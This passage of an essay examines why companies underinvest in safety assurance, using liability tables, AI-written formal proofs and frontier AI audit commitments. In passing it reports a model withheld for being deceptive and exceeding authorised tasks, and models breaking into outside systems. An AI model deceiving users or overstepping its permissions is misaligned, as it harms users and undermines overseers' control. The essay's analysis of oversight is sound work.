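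Anderson adds that the person who chooses a product is often not the one who suffers when it fails. Managers knowingly buy second-rate products from famous suppliers because nobody gets fired for it. Speed can also matter more than quality, because many software products become more valuable as more people use them, and the company that arrives first may keep the market. Anderson considers "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a perfectly rational approach in such a market.

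Better information would not fully solve this problem, because some of the people who benefit from safety are not customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that someone might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer but probably wouldn't spend $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon.

### A project worth $5 million that nobody buys

Suppose a company makes control systems for factories. A $2 million assurance project would reduce the chance of a serious accident over the product's life from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $500 million of damage. The project would reduce the expected damage by $5 million, so it is worth $3 million more to society than it costs.

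The maker would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits, repairs and lost sales. Its customers would bear two fifths, and people who live near the factories the rest. Spending $2 million would therefore save the maker only $1 million on average. If it cares only about money, it won't spend the $2 million, even if it has estimated the risk perfectly.

| What changes | Value of the project to the maker | Cost | Does it go ahead? |
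|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1m | $2m | No |
| Customers can see the benefit and pay for their share | Up to $3m | $2m | Yes |
| The maker is liable for all the damage | $5m | $2m | Yes |
| The maker is liable for all of it but owns only $100m | $1m | $2m | No |
| The maker needs a certificate to earn a $20m profit | $21m | $2m | Yes |
| Better tools cut the cost by three quarters | $1m | $0.5m | Yes |

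Partial liability can change the decision, because the project breaks even once the maker bears 40% of the damage. There is some evidence that this works in practice. Anderson compared what happened when customers disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

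But a company can't pay more in damages than it has. In the fourth row of the table, the maker is liable for $500 million but would be bankrupt after the first $100 million, so it decides as if it were liable for only a fifth of the full amount. No AI company could pay for the worst outcomes that Byrnes and Yudkowsky fear, which might leave nobody alive to sue. Liability also depends on courts tracing the harm back to the product, which is much easier for a burst vessel than for advice that a chatbot gave someone two years earlier.

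Mandatory certification gives the maker a stronger motive, because it can't sell the product without the certificate. This is why the company in Dodds's story cared so much about compliance testing. However, the maker then wants the certificate more than the safety. Suppose a project costing $300,000 would earn the same certificate but reduce the chance of an accident by only a tenth of a percentage point. By choosing it, the maker would save $1.7 million and give up $900,000 of its own expected benefit. Society would get $500,000 of protection instead of $5 million.

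Whether certification works depends heavily on who does the checking and who pays them. Anderson compares two arrangements for evaluating secure computer systems. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under a later European scheme, copied by the international Common Criteria, the seller paid a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation. Sellers could then look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. The threat of losing their licences was supposed to keep laboratories honest, but Anderson did not find the results satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputes he worked on.

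Cheaper tools avoid these difficulties because once the project costs less than $1 million, the maker will buy it for its own benefit, without a new law or certificate. But tools may reduce only part of the cost. If $1.2 million of the original $2 million is spent working out the requirements and agreeing with the customer on what the proof should cover, the project would still be too expensive even if the proofs were free.

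### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification is a good test of what cheaper tools can achieve because it used to be so expensive. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and required 200,000 lines of proof. Research funding paid for this work, so it did not show that a commercial customer would pay for verification.

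Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. Language models sometimes make things up, but this matters much less in proofs than in legal advice. A proof checker, which is a small and carefully checked program, rejects every invalid proof, and the model then tries again. Kleppmann also thought AI would increase demand for proofs, because people would otherwise have to review all the code that AI writes.

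Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone. The 180 million lines come to about 1.5 million per library, which is seven times the length of the seL4 proof. The proof checker can check proofs of this length, which no person could sensibly read.

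The two achievements are not directly comparable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the new proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs below 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They establish that the program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed built-in check. The seL4 proof makes a much stronger claim, that the code matches a detailed description of what the kernel should do. A program can meet the weaker claim and still give wrong results, as a currency converter would if it always used last year's exchange rates.

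Still, attackers often get into systems through crashes and memory errors, so the weaker property is worth having. It was also unusually easy to specify. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any makes it crash. The tests already defined where the inputs go in and what counts as a failure, so Anthropic and Theorem could turn them into proofs without a long discussion of what each library was for. This fits the prediction in *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) that proofs would become easy to produce before specifications did.

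AI may also change how much companies gain from assurance. Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs. Companies that accepted the expected losses from their bugs may have done so when a skilled attacker needed several weeks to find one. In the invented example, suppose a successful attack became more likely and the same project removed three percentage points of risk instead of one. The project would then be worth $3 million to the maker and would pay for itself even at the old price.

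Tweag (2026), reporting on a small experiment with AI-written proofs, says most software projects used to decide that they could not recoup the cost of formal methods, but that this opinion is changing. Even when verified code exists, however, organisations sometimes don't adopt it, as astrangeattractor points out in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* More capable AI can write the proofs, but that alone won't get a busy company to replace software that seems to be working.

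The proofs also apply to ordinary code, not to Claude's own behavior. Dodds ranks a general conversational AI as even harder to specify than a web browser, and nobody has a specification for Claude that a proof could start from.

Proofs that take little effort to produce can still strengthen the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that enforces the payment agent's daily limit. A proof would make that program a better guard, as long as somebody has set the right limit and connected everything properly. A proof that Anthropic's test software could not crash would not have stopped the company's models from breaking into outside systems, because the software was working and the internet connection was open.

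### Do AI companies face the same market?

Customers of AI companies have even more trouble judging what they buy than the plant owner with two brochures, because most of them see only the product and what the developer chooses to publish about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Akerlof's terms. Careful developers pay more for safety, while careless ones can make similar claims for less. The paper also describes a conflict within each company, because the people deciding whether a model is safe to release work for an organisation that wants to release it quickly. Managers may press safety teams to examine less, or to approve a model early to meet a deadline.

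Developers sometimes give up sales anyway. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

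OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since no regulator made it stop. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. It probably also lost little by doing so, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people. The maker in the invented example would willingly fix a fault that put off its customers, but would still turn down the project that protected the neighbours.

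In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for binding rules on the leading AI companies. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

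A company can sincerely want a law requiring something that it could do voluntarily but is unwilling to do alone. Suppose that waiting 90 days would cost a developer $1 billion, mostly because customers would switch to a rival that doesn't wait. If a law makes every rival wait as well, most of those customers stay.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a less flattering explanation. According to Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, because an established company can afford a large compliance department more easily than a new competitor can. Both explanations may be partly true. Much would depend on how the rules affected the leading companies. If Anthropic merely wanted protection from competitors, it would be strange for it to want a power to stop its own training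 runs. A long list of required documents that only large companies could produce would deserve more suspicion.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits to make safety easier for outsiders to see. Independent experts would get secure access to a developer's confidential information, check the developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company uses it only internally.

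The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can support. At the lowest of four *AI Assurance Levels*, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to become the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend the second level for the leading companies in the near future. That level requires more access to confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels.

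These AI Assurance Levels resemble safety integrity levels (SILs), but a SIL limits how often a safety function may fail, while an AI Assurance Level indicates how far a reader can trust the auditor's findings, which could be that the company is doing badly. Somebody still has to decide how safe a system must be, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards.

Brundage and colleagues also address Anderson's problem of laboratories that compete to please their customers. Under their proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent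 on the companies they examine. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the idea, though they also know the practical obstacles.

An audit that customers trusted would help in the case described in the table's second row, where customers pay for safety once they can recognise it. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to have an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries. They also hope audits will give insurers the information they need to cover harm from AI, which some insurers currently exclude altogether. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would have its own reasons to ask for evidence of safety.

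Audits do less to protect the people living near the factory. If auditing remains voluntary, careful companies will bear the cost and careless ones can opt out. Brundage and colleagues recognise this as a risk to both the careful companies and the public, so they want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence.

### Six companies and their auditors

The American government has so far chosen a voluntary version. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) had already noted that it raised questions about enforcement.

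The agreement originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
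| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get an independent committee of the board to meet and check that the company is complying |

Outside auditors at all six companies would be clearly better than none, and public deadlines make inaction embarrassing. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadline for auditors also comes a month before the deadline for minimum standards, which each company sets internally. A company could meet all five deadlines with a lenient auditor who checks it against its own weak standards.

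This is close to the arrangement that disappointed Anderson, because the company being examined chooses the examiner. Here the examiner does not even risk losing a licence. Customers will learn much more from the agreement if the auditors publish findings that the companies dislike. METR has already done this with Anthropic's risk reports, so an evaluator can be critical of a developer that cooperates with it.

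### Customers who do pay for safety

Some buyers have paid even for expensive proofs. Dodds lists significant teams or projects at Amazon's cloud business, Meta, chip makers such as Intel, cryptocurrency companies and parts of the American government. DARPA, the American military research agency, paid for verified software that controlled an unmanned helicopter, which then withstood an attack by professional hackers.

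Most of these buyers would bear much of the loss themselves. Amazon runs its cryptographic library in its own services, so a serious flaw would affect Amazon immediately. A chip maker can't rewire a faulty circuit with an update. A cryptocurrency company may never recover stolen money. These buyers also employ people who can understand what a proof covers, so they are less likely than most customers to mistake a good product for a bad one.

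Cheaper methods have a wider market. In *The Business Case for Formal Methods*, Wayne recommends checking a system's design before anyone writes the code. He leaves out proofs about code because designs are "a much easier sell". In his demonstration, companies trade carbon credits. Acme offers the same credit to Nologo and Brandco. Brandco accepts first and becomes the owner. Nologo then accepts its old offer, and the system takes the credit away from Brandco, which never agreed to sell. Wayne described the rules in 50 lines in five minutes, and a program found the fault in two seconds.

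Wayne reports larger savings in real projects. Amazon found a bug in one of its storage services that appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps and would have lost customers' data. An engineer later estimated that this kind of modelling had cut two months off a four-month schedule. Wayne sells training in the method, so he has a reason to choose successes, and he led one of the projects he cites. But his examples are consistent with Dodds's experience, and both men found that customers will buy assurance that costs little and helps them soon.

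AI developers can expect to sell some kinds of safety on the same terms. A hospital will pay for evidence that a model gets doses right, because the hospital would have to deal with the mistakes and could count them. It has much less reason to pay extra for the model to refuse to help a stranger make a weapon, or for auditors to examine the unreleased models that a developer uses to build the next generation.
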